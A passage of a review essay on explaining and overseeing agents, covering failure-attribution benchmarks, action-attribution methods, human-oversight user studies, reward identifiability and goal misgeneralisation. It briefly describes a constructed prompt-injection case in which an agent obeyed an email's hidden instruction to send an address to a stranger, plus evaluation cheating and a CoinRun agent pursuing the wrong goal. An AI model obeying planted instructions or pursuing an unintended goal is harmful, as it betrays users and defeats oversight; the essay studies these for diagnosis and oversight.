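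- **Differences between models.** At least 10% of the remaining variation had to be between models, not between runs of the same model.

Of the 318 features, 179 passed the first test, 118 also passed the second, and 79 passed all three. Zhao and colleagues then used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying dimensions that explain why many features vary together, and found six.

| Trait | What a high-scoring model does | Source |
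|---|---|---|
| Planful | States its next move at almost every step | Labelled actions |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just observed before acting | Labelled actions |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences, not terse notes | Words |
| Responsible | Uses words like "we", "you" and "please" | Words |
| Energetic | Narrates its own checking, with words like "Great" | Words |
| Absolutist | Uses words like "not", "never" and "always" | Words |

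Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most planful model and GPT-5.1 the least. Some of the trait names are broader than the measurements behind them. For example, a model counts as "responsible" if it writes politely and as if working with the reader, which is not evidence that it acts responsibly.

The researchers repeated the analysis 12 times, leaving out a different type of task each time, to test whether the traits depended on any one type. The planful and deliberate traits always came back almost unchanged. The language traits were less stable. The analysis found four of them in only half of the repeats and between three and six in the others. The absolutist trait disappeared when the researchers left out dialogue tasks.

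The more serious doubt is about the labels. One person labelled 56 steps from eight trajectories, and the researchers compared these labels with the model's using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.30 overall, but only 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning, the categories behind the two most stable traits. The model found planning in 22 steps and the person in 11. For reasoning, the counts were 18 and 8.

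Stability across tasks doesn't remove this doubt, because labelling errors can be stable too. If the labelling model counts every "let me check the file" as a plan, then models that write this way will appear to plan often on every task. A model that plans in reasoning text missing from the log would appear to plan less than it does. The language traits avoid labelling errors because they don't depend on the labels. The human check used only one annotator and 56 steps, so the annotator may have been less accurate than the labelling model.

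Zhao and colleagues also found that more planful models succeed more often (r = 0.38), and conclude that planfulness directly helps. But newer models are also more planful (r = 0.42), and they may succeed more often for other reasons.

### Which step caused the failure?

A developer whose agent has failed usually wants to find the first step that went wrong. Finding that step is a good test of a language model that reads transcripts, because we can compare the model's answer with a person's.

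*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard benchmark, Who&When, which covers teams of language-model agents that divide a task between them. It contains 184 failed runs, all using GPT-4o, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the earliest decisive error. In 2025, the best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for finding the step where the error occurred was right 14.2% of the time.

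Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several in October 2026 by simply asking them. They used short logs, which averaged nine steps, and long ones, which averaged 29.

| Model | Short logs: right agent | Short logs: right step | Long logs: right agent | Long logs: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
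| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The differences between the top models mean little. Every percentage for the long logs is a multiple of 1/28, so the test probably had 28 long runs, and Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 at picking the right step by one run. The test shows more clearly that even the best models pick the wrong step about half the time in short logs and more often in long ones. A 29-step log is also far shorter than the run that *Transect* describes.

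Zheng and colleagues suspected that models contain more information about the faulty step than their answers show. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find the step from a model's internal activations. For a small open model, Qwen 7B, the probe found the right step in 47.6% of short logs, while the best of three prompting methods found it in 14.3%. They then altered the activations to steer the model's answer towards the step that some of its internal components focused on, which raised its accuracy to 30.2%.

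The comparison favours the probe, however, because it was trained on labelled failures and the prompted model was not. Part of the probe's advantage may therefore come from learning where this benchmark's errors tend to occur. A step's position does seem to help locate the error. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) adjusts each step's score for its position, among other things, and finds the faulty step more accurately than methods based on language models, without generating any text.

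Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, look at a harder kind of failure, in which the agent gives a plausible but wrong answer. Their benchmark contains 693 trajectories averaging 7.6 steps, and 443 of them end in such an answer. The step to find is the earliest one whose correction would have led to the right result:

t* = min { t : the original answer is wrong, but correcting step t makes it right }

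Of the 13 models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 41.1% of steps correct, compared with 8.7% for guessing. Tool-use errors were the hardest to locate, and the five commercial models averaged only 11.6% on them. GPT-5 also did worse on longer runs, falling from 40.3% on runs of up to five steps to 23.9% on runs of 11 or more. These models are older than the ones in the table above. Liu and colleagues also made the test harder by excluding every run on which four language models had agreed, so the scores probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary runs.

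The definition can leave a failure with no responsible step. Suppose an agent misreads a date early in a run and later makes an unrelated arithmetic error, and either mistake alone would spoil the answer. If the agent still makes the arithmetic error after someone corrects the date, no single correction makes the answer right. The courier robot's two clusters of crashes raise the same difficulty. The definition also describes an experiment, but the annotators worked by reading, with suggestions from language models, so their labels are careful judgements about what a correction would have done.

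People don't always agree on those judgements either. In *AgentHallu*, annotators initially chose the same step 77.9% of the time, although they could see the right answer. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports 91.2% agreement on customer-service tasks but only 66.7% on software-engineering tasks. These figures are probably too high, because they leave out runs where no two of the three annotators agreed. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) tests how much such disagreement matters by scoring six methods repeatedly, each time using a randomly chosen annotator's answer for each of 294 runs.

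Language models disagree with each other as well. *ReCast* (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 for the root cause of 1,496 failed runs. Their valid answers were unanimous for 766 runs, and two of the three models agreed on another 346. People settled the remaining 384. Because the models' agreed answers became the benchmark's labels, a new method can score well on those runs by making the same mistakes as these three models.

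### Why did the agent do that?

Some worrying actions don't lead to failure. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks about a late parcel and immediately receives a refund. The customer is happy, so nothing registers as an error, but the company would like to know why the agent gave the refund. The agent's memory contained earlier refunds that had earned high ratings.

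Their method looks for the parts of the transcript that made the action more likely. It divides the transcript into components, each of which is one thing the agent received or produced, and works in two stages. First, it reveals the components to the model one at a time and calculates the probability of the action the agent eventually took:

gᵢ = log p(action | components 1 to i) − log p(action | components 1 to i − 1)

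A large gain g means that component i made the action much more likely. For example, suppose opening an email raises the probability that an assistant will send out private data from 0.1% to 60%. The email's gain is then log(0.6 / 0.001), or about 6.4.

The second stage scores each sentence s in the most influential components. It adds two quantities: how much the log probability of the action falls when the sentence is missing, and how well the sentence on its own supports the action compared with the full text. The full text cancels out of the sum, which leaves

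score(s) = log p(action | s alone) − log p(action | everything up to that component except s)

A sentence therefore scores highly if it can produce the action by itself and the rest of the text can't.

The researchers tested this on eight cases they had constructed with the open model Llama 3.1 70B. In one, an email contained hidden instructions to ignore the user and send an address to a stranger, and the agent obeyed. The method picked out the email and, within it, the sentence that began with the instruction to ignore everything else. In another, a financial assistant that was supposed to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced this to an earlier message in which the user said an expensive laptop had paid for itself.

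Five people marked the sentences they thought had caused each action, and the researchers kept only those that all five had marked. The method's top sentence was one of these 94% of the time, compared with 81% when the ranking used only the drop in probability from removing a sentence. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because there were only eight cases, some with very obvious causes, and the test measures agreement with people's guesses about the model, not whether those guesses were right.

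Repetition can also mislead the method. If two memories both recommend refunds, the first may take most of the gain because the action is already likely when the second appears. Removing either one may then change little. An agent's own statement that it will now issue a refund could also have a large gain, although it would mostly restate the decision. (Whether such statements reflect the computation that produced the action is a separate problem.)

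To use this method, the analyst must be able to run the agent's own model on shortened and edited versions of the transcript and get the probability of a specified action each time. This is possible with an open model like Llama, but the provider of a closed model would have to supply the probabilities. Using a different model would show what made the action likely for that model, which may behave differently.

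### Invented patterns and missed ones

Measurements partly support the objection that this method uses one unreliable system to describe another. Reader models often choose the wrong step, and in the study of traits they agreed only weakly with a person about what an agent was doing.

The result can also depend on which model reads the transcript. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) compared three models at checking whether an agent's written reasoning fits its answer, and found that the choice of model mattered. It then used the same model throughout to keep its measurements on the same scale. That makes comparisons fairer, but every measurement will share that model's mistakes. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) used reader models to find real flaws in widely used benchmarks, including some that random manual checks would probably have missed.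 But accuracy varied with the benchmark, the kind of flaw and the reader model, so the paper recommends using these models to guide human review rather than to certify that a benchmark is sound.

False alarms are the easier problem to deal with. Suppose ten of an evaluator's 1,000 runs involve cheating, and a reader model flags 90% of the cheating runs and 5% of the honest ones. It will flag about 59 runs, of which only nine involve cheating. But a person can check 59 runs, especially with links to the relevant passages, and discard the false alarms.

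The tenth cheating run is among the 941 that the model didn't flag. Someone who read 100 of those at random would have about an 11% chance of finding it. An evaluator can plant known examples of cheating among the transcripts to estimate how many the model misses, but the estimate will hold only for the kinds of cheating they planted.

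## Whether summaries improve people's judgements of agents

A person usually decides what to do about the agent, whether a formula or a language model selects the moments. Designers of summaries believe that summaries help people make better decisions. They cite experiments such as those with *Ms. Pac-Man*, in which viewers of HIGHLIGHTS clips picked the better player more often than viewers of random clips. Critics answer that picking the better player is a fairly easy test, and that many other studies measured only whether people felt they understood the agent.

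In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) side with the critics. They argue that self-ratings measure what people think of an explanation, not whether it helps them do anything. If an explanation is meant for finding faults, researchers should measure whether people can use it to find them. They propose a set of tasks with right answers, so that researchers can compare methods.

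The courier robot's owner might have to choose between two robots, predict which way one of them will turn at the next doorway, say what it is trying to achieve, or decide when to take over from it. These tasks require different knowledge. An owner who saw one robot fall down the stairs could choose the other robot without being able to do any of the remaining tasks, so success at one task is weak evidence that the owner can do the others.

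### Choosing between agents

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, tested two kinds of explanation together, the choice of video clips and saliency maps. A saliency map marks the parts of the input that most affected a decision, and the researchers laid these maps over the video in green. They divided 133 people into four groups, which saw either random clips or clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with or without the maps.

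The participants watched three neural-network agents play *Ms. Pac-Man*. One had trained on the normal game score, one earned reward only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. Each summary had five clips with the score hidden.

They first had to change the HIGHLIGHTS formula. This version of the game has nine actions, some of which overlap, and two of the agents were clearly biased against certain actions, so the lowest Q-value could be arbitrarily low. They therefore measured importance as the highest Q-value minus the second highest. The new formula would miss the courier robot's stair edge, as would IxDRL's substitute for riskiness.

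For each pair of agents, participants chose which one should play on their behalf. The table shows how often they chose the better player, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

| Clips | Without saliency maps | With saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 70% | 71% |

The advantage of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV over random clips was significant without maps (p = 0.014) but not with them (p = 0.18). The maps may have helped people who saw random clips (p = 0.062), but they made almost no difference for people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips.

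This supports the earlier *Ms. Pac-Man* results and extends them to agents based on neural networks. Ofra Amir, who helped design HIGHLIGHTS, worked on both studies, and both used the same game, so this isn't an independent replication. The advantage seems to shrink when all the agents play decently, as *I Don't Think So* found.

People can learn more about how agents play without getting better at choosing between them. *GANterfactual-RL* tested this on 81 people, again with three *Ms. Pac-Man* agents. Everyone saw five states that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV selected for each agent. Two of the three groups also saw an altered image of each state, meant to show what would have made the agent act differently. For example, if Pac-Man takes a detour, but takes the direct route in an altered image without the ghost, it was probably avoiding the ghost.

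Participants had to name the object that mattered most to each agent. People who saw the images from the paper's new method averaged 1.65 correct answers out of 3, compared with 0.8 for people who saw no altered images (p = 0.001). But they were no better at choosing which agent would score more points or survive longer. The paper suggests that this choice also requires knowledge of the game. An aggressive agent can earn more points by hunting ghosts, even if it dies sooner, but many people assume the agent that survives longest will score the most.

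The gain in understanding is a little puzzling, because many of the altered images were wrong. When the researchers showed them to the three agents, only 46% to 59% of them led the agent to take the intended action. Perhaps the images helped partly by drawing people's attention to particular objects.

### Predicting what happens next

Predicting an agent's next action is easy to score, but Gyevnar and Towers warn that the answer may be easy to guess and may reveal little about behaviour over hundreds of steps. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) gave people this task with saliency maps of Pac-Man. In one example, 60% of the people with maps predicted that Pac-Man would keep going down towards the pellets below, which anyone who knows the rules might predict without a map.

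Harder prediction tests have had mixed results. People who watched the car in Huang, Held and colleagues' study predicted the manoeuvres they had seen better than the opposite manoeuvres. In Frost and colleagues' maze, people who saw critical states did worse than they would have by guessing.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* studies larger units of behaviour. Its agents work as a team, for example to rescue victims and put out fires, but each one acts on its own limited view. The method combines the sequences in which the agents completed their tasks into one diagram. An arrow between two tasks means one came before the other, and tasks with no path between them have no known order. For the user study, the researchers turned the diagrams into a table of who does what, a list of ordering rules and the three most frequent plans from 100 runs.

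Twenty people used this summary and a baseline that showed a separate graph for each agent. They answered questions about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task had to come before another. They did better with the new summary, but it stated much of this information outright. The result therefore shows that people could look things up more accurately in the summary, but not that they could predict what the team would do in a situation it left out.

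A second study, with 21 people, came closer to testing prediction. Participants read explanations of when agents do a task, why they don't do it under certain conditions, or what they do next. The new explanations included conditions that "may" apply, which the baseline explanations left out. Participants answered significantly more prediction questions of all three kinds correctly with the new explanations.

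Summaries can therefore help people predict behaviour that the summaries describe or illustrate. The evidence that people can extend this knowledge to new situations is much weaker, and the maze result shows that a summary can mislead them.

### Naming the agent's goal

Huber and colleagues also asked participants to choose up to three objects most important to each agent's strategy. Participants gained points for correct objects and lost points for irrelevant ones, and the table shows the average total for all three agents.

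| Clips | Without saliency maps | With saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.5 | 0.73 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 2.5 | 2.55 |

People who saw selected clips did significantly better, with maps (p = 0.00003) or without them (p = 0.008). The maps may have made random clips less useful. Huber and colleagues tested only whether maps improved the score and got p = 0.965, which corresponds to about 0.035 for a test of whether maps lowered it. This interpretation was made after the fact, so it is only a hint.

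The maps seemed slightly more useful when people described the agents' strategies in their own words. Among people who watched HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, descriptions scored 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without (p = 0.088), mainly because people with maps noticed that the agents attended mostly to the area around Pac-Man. The clips revealed more than the maps did about what the agents were pursuing, such as power pills.

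Most participants seem to have ignored the maps, since fewer than a third of their explanations mentioned the green areas. Others may have misread them. In pilot tests, some people thought an agent was good because its attention was spread widely, when it hadn't learned what was important. The maps also didn't distinguish well between actions, so they were a poor guide to why an agent went left rather than right. People with training in AI seemed to choose between agents better with maps, but there were only four or five of them in each group.

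Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked people directly about agents' goals. They trained four *Ms. Pac-Man* agents with different reward functions. One earned reward for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and then the ghosts that the pills make edible, and one for surviving. The fourth lost reward for every step it stayed alive, so it learned to die quickly.

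Each of 100 participants saw four kinds of explanation and answered four questions about each. Every question showed a moment from the game with an explanation of what an agent was doing, and the participant chose the agent's goal from the list of four. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants also rated how well they understood each kind of explanation, from 1 to 5.

| What people saw | Correct | Self-rated understanding |
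|---|---|---|
| A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| A description and chart of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| A sentence stating the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| A saliency map for the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

With the video, 44 people got at least three of the four questions right, compared with between five and nine for each of the other explanations. If everyone had guessed, about five would have done so.

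People who watched the video still confused goals that lead to similar behaviour. They recognised the agent that hunted pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time, but the one that ate dots only 40.5% of the time. For the dot-eating agent, more answers named pills and ghosts (46) than dots (41). For the agent whose goal was to die, 45 answers out of 100 were right, 28 named pills and ghosts, and 21 named survival. An agent that runs at a ghost to die may look much like one that runs at it to eat it.

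The results for expected rewards depended heavily on one goal. In 50.5% of cases, people identified the agent that was trying to die, probably because it was the only one with negative expected rewards. The average for the other three goals was about 30%.

When people knew only the next action, they were right most often about the agent whose goal was survival (46.5%). But they chose survival for 36% of all answers, so part of this success may come from assuming that agents want to stay alive. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people consider important for a given goal differ from those a neural network relies on.

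This is strong evidence that knowing an agent's next action doesn't reveal its goal, but it is weaker evidence about summaries. The video showed a stretch of behaviour, while the saliency map and the sentence each covered a single decision. Nobody saw ordinary clips of the same length, so the video may have worked only because people saw more of what the agent did. The study also didn't include HIGHLIGHTS. Towers and colleagues add that some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, that the main questions had no attention checks, and that the agents sometimes did poorly at their own goals.

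Rerunning the survey with the same four agents and a few more groups would settle much of this. One group would see random clips, another would see HIGHLIGHTS clips, and a third would see clips chosen to distinguish between the candidate goals, with each set of clips as long as the training video. The survey should also include a "none of these" option, because a developer investigating a real agent can't be certain that any list contains the right answer. Nobody seems to have repeated the study.

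### Feeling informed

The ratings in the table are a poor guide to accuracy. People thought they understood the next-action sentences almost as well as the videos, but they were correct about half as often with the sentences. They rated the expected rewards lowest, but their accuracy with them was the second highest.

People's confidence in an individual answer was only a slightly better guide to whether it was right, and it was useful only with the videos, the explanation that worked. Accuracy with the videos rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. With the next-action sentences, people were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers, but only about 28% of those were right.

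*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a study of how well people predict an AI's decisions. The researchers varied how much of the explanation was correct. When it was fully correct, 59% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and 37% still agreed when only 55% of it was correct. The five self-ratings correlated strongly with each other (0.65 to 0.83) but weakly with prediction accuracy (0.24 at most), and were related to it only when the explanations were fully correct.

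A preference for one summary over another may therefore be weak evidence that it helps people judge agents. In *From Actions to Words*, 192 people compared HIGHLIGHTS videos with summaries written by a language model, and 75.5% thought the text was better for understanding the agent. They then matched a summary to the right agent, and neither format led to significantly more correct answers on any of the three questions, although people who had read the text were more confident on one of them (p = 0.0008).

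Self-ratings can also fail to reflect real improvements. In *GANterfactual-RL*, people who saw the new method's altered images understood the agents' strategies better than people who saw none, but were no more satisfied. In the study of 20 people judging teams of agents, participants gave their ratings after learning how many questions they had answered correctly, yet the new summary scored higher on only one of seven ratings, completeness.

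Ratings are useful for finding out whether people will want to use a tool, but a study that relies on ratings alone adds little evidence about whether explanations improve people's judgements. *CausalXRL* (2026), for example, treats an average rating of 4.63 for understanding as a sign that its explanations were highly effective. Towers and colleagues cite a survey in which only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning included any user study.

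### Deciding when to step in

In the *Pong* and driving studies, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues asked people when they would take control from an agent. More recent studies with language-model agents use more realistic tasks and more experienced participants, but most test whether someone can find an error, which is only part of deciding whether to step in.

Better displays help people find information in a log. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes VibeTrace, which turns a coding agent's run into a diagram with failed actions in red. Twenty people who had used coding agents answered ten questions about real runs, such as where an error occurred and what caused it. They were right 95% of the time with the diagram and 76% with the original log, and took 44 seconds per question instead of 100. In a smaller test of *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered 93% of questions correctly, compared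 with 80% using an existing tool.

These gains are substantial, but the participants had a specific question to answer each time. A supervisor often doesn't know that anything is wrong, and the worst errors may not be highlighted.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied errors of this kind. They ran three studies, each with 12 people, using an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, employees of a large technology company asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

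The second study compared three kinds of summary, which the researchers wrote by hand. Participants judged whether the agent's answers were correct, and the table shows how often they recognised wrong answers.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged accurately |
|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% |
| Text with links to the evidence | 52% |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% |

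The ranking is tentative because each type of summary was tested on different tasks, and only two of the tasks had wrong answers. The participants' reasons are more informative than the ranking. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A summary of the main steps can encourage this mistake, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still copy the wrong price. But people also felt lost when a summary didn't show the process at all.

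For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the checklist. People found errors faster with it (by about 0.65 standard deviations), but their accuracy barely improved (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). These estimates are rough because the study had 12 people, but the pattern is worrying, since people confident in a wrong answer have little reason to keep checking.

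*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar result from a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. The participants were confident but missed defects that caused no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults.

Explanations may help people more while they are still learning to work with an agent. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), explanations didn't improve teams' peak performance, but teams given spoken explanations seemed to improve faster. The paper also cites earlier evidence that explanations can make experts perform worse, perhaps by disrupting methods that already work for them.

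The evidence so far suggests that summaries help people find things in a log faster, but not that they help people decide reliably when to step in. Most of the studies with language-model agents used finished runs, where the viewer can't stop the agent. During a run, stopping the agent has drawbacks, and the agent may correct its own mistake if left alone.

*When to Intervene?* (2026) could support a better test. It contains 1,259 runs of agents using websites and office software, and marks when each of 1,403 errors began and whether the agent recovered. Researchers could show experienced users these runs one step at a time, along with runs without errors, and let them stop the agent at any point. One group would get the full log, another a random selection of steps and a third a summary, all with the same reading time. Participants would earn money for stopping an agent before an error it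 wouldn't have fixed, and lose money for stopping it needlessly. Some summaries should leave out the error, to measure how often people let the agent continue because the summary looked fine.

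## Whether behaviour can reveal which goal an agent pursues

The people who tried to name the goals of *Ms. Pac-Man* agents were often wrong, even when choosing from a list of four. Better summaries might help, but the log may not contain enough information to identify the goal.

The optimistic view is that purposeful behaviour reveals its purpose. Suppose the courier robot reaches the mail room from the lift, from the far end of the building, and by a detour when someone blocks the corridor. The obvious explanation is that it is trying to reach the mail room, and anyone who accepts this can predict what it will do when someone blocks a different corridor. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe beliefs, intentions and goals as the most natural terms for predicting what an agent will do, even in situations that nobody can test thoroughly.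 But assuming that a model of the world guides the agent, they derive limits on how well anyone can predict its actions in new environments from its behaviour alone.

Behaviour can at least show that an agent has some goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) estimated whether a path through a small maze came from an agent heading for a particular square or from a policy with no goal. One agent kept going to the place where its target used to be, and the method gave a 99.99% probability that its path was goal-directed. The probability was only 7% for another agent, which got stuck when it started from a new place. The list of candidate goals was complete because it contained every accessible square, but Langosco and colleagues admit that such a list is hard to draw up for larger environments and that the calculation soon becomes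 impractical.

Proofs support the pessimistic view that many goals fit any record of an agent's behaviour, however long. Some of these ambiguities matter much less than others.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose someone adds an extra term to the courier robot's reward at every step:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor, and Φ, the "potential", assigns a number to each state. Over a whole trip, the extra terms add up to

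[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The two terms containing Φ(s₁) cancel, then the two containing Φ(s₂), and so on, until only the term for the starting state is left. The robot can't change where it starts, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and the best policy doesn't change. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit this result to a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues.

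For example, let Φ be 10 in the lift and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 0.9. The robot now earns 9 points for entering the lift and loses 10 for leaving it. If it leaves one step later, the loss counts for 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the ride earns nothing overall. The robot would take the same routes as before, though someone who read the new reward function might think it had a special interest in lifts. This ambiguity doesn't matter to anyone who only wants to predict the robot, because the two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every building.

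Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a more troubling ambiguity. They were writing about inferring what humans want, but the mathematics applies to any agent. Behaviour depends on a reward function R and on a planner p, the procedure that turns the reward function into a policy p(R). An observer sees only the policy. Define the opposite planner, −p, as the one that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

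(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

An agent that perfectly maximises a reward function R acts identically to one that perfectly minimises −R. For example, a courier robot whose reward function penalises deliveries will deliver every parcel on time if it always picks the action with the lowest reward. More generally, any reward function is compatible with any policy, because the agent's planner, the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy, could produce that policy whatever the reward.

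Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour doesn't help identify its goal if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only two minus signs to the program. A planner that ignores the reward needs little more than a description of the policy, which any explanation has to reproduce anyway. They argue, though they can't prove it, that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complicated than these absurd ones, because it has to specify the agent's biases in detail. Watching the agent in more environments won't necessarily help either.

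People often agree about what others want, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation. Developers of AI agents can assume that an agent is very unlikely to be perfectly minimising its reward, because they know that training pushes it towards higher reward. This assumption is much less help in explaining ordinary failures. When a *Frogger* agent doesn't cross the river, its reward function may have punished drowning too heavily, or it may see the game in a way that makes it overcautious. Sequeira and Gervasio trained one agent of each kind, and a clip of a frog that stays on the road could come from either.

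### What an ideal observer could recover

Even if we assume that the agent always maximises its reward, its behaviour reveals little about its reward function. It shows which action is best in each state but not how much better that action is than the others. If the courier robot never hits the door frame, the penalty for a collision could be 1 point or 1,000.

An agent that makes occasional mistakes reveals more about its goal, provided that it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Maximum-entropy training, which adds a bonus for randomness with weight α, produces this pattern. Suppose α is 1 and the robot chooses only between left and right at the doorway. If it goes right once in 100 visits, the gap between the two Q-values is ln 99, or about 4.6. If it goes right once in 1,000 visits, the gap is about 6.9.

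Cao and colleagues worked out exactly what remains unknown for such an agent, even when the observer knows its policy perfectly. Its action probabilities satisfy α log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V here includes the bonus. The Q-value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Substituting this for Q and rearranging gives

R(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × (average of V(s′))

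The policy determines the first term on the right but not V, and Cao and colleagues prove that every choice of V gives a reward function that produces the same policy. One number per state is therefore undetermined. The courier robot has three kinds of state and three actions, so its reward function contains nine numbers. Its policy gives two independent probabilities per state, six in total, which leaves three numbers undetermined. The undetermined part is again the potential term, with Φ = −V, averaged over the possible next states.

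Observing an agent with a different discount rate can remove this freedom. Suppose another robot has the same reward function, including the lift bonus, but discounts by 0.5 per step. It still earns 9 for entering the lift but loses 5 for leaving one step later, so it gains 4 points from a pointless ride. An observer who saw both robots could tell that the bonus was there. Cao and colleagues prove that observing two agents with the same reward function but different discount rates, or sufficiently different environments, is generally enough to determine that function up to an added constant, which doesn't affect behaviour. *Identifiability* treats the reward as depending only on the state and action. If it can also depend on the next state, potential terms stay hidden in every environment as long as the discount rate is the same.

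The observer also has to know the discount rates. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) shows that if the assumed rates are wrong, the true reward function may not be among those that fit the observed behaviour. With enough different agents, however, only a small set of rates fits.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that whether ambiguity about a reward function matters depends on what the observer will use the inferred function for. Suppose the courier robot can take a ramp worth 7 points or call a lift that arrives promptly half the time. One candidate reward function gives 10 points for a prompt lift and 0 for a late one, and another reverses these values. The lift is worth 5 on average under both, so the robot takes the ramp. If someone repairs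 the lift so that it is always prompt, a robot with the first reward function will take the lift, and one with the second will still take the ramp. No amount of data from before the repair could have shown which the robot would do. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the effects of actions change, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly may imply almost anything about the new behaviour.

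The theorem about two environments also assumes that the agent acts optimally in both. A trained neural network usually keeps its old policy in a new environment and may do badly there, so its behaviour there may reveal the limits of its training instead of its reward function.

### Places the agent never went

All of these ambiguities remain with unlimited data, and real logs also have limited coverage. A summary can show only the situations the agent met, and an agent that maximises its reward perfectly may never enter large parts of its environment. Skalse and colleagues show that such an agent's record leaves the reward in those places almost unconstrained. If the courier robot never goes to the basement, there could be any penalty there, or a reward too small to be worth the trip.

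A noisy agent will eventually visit every place it can reach, but this may take much longer than the period the log covers. The log also can't show how the agent would behave in places it can't reach. Unlike the ambiguities above, limited coverage is easy to remedy if someone can run the agent, because they can place it where it hasn't been. Choosing clips from the old log more carefully can't supply this missing behaviour.

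### The coin at the end of the level

*CoinRun* is a video game in which the player starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else, and it learned to play well. But "get the coin" and "go right" lead to the same actions in these levels. Every clip from training would show the agent running to the coin, so no selection of those clips could show which goal it had learned.

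When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which means the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin as its example.

A success rate could have hidden the problem by making the agent look like one that wants coins and sometimes fails. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment, in which the trained agent was tested on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin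 in view behind it.

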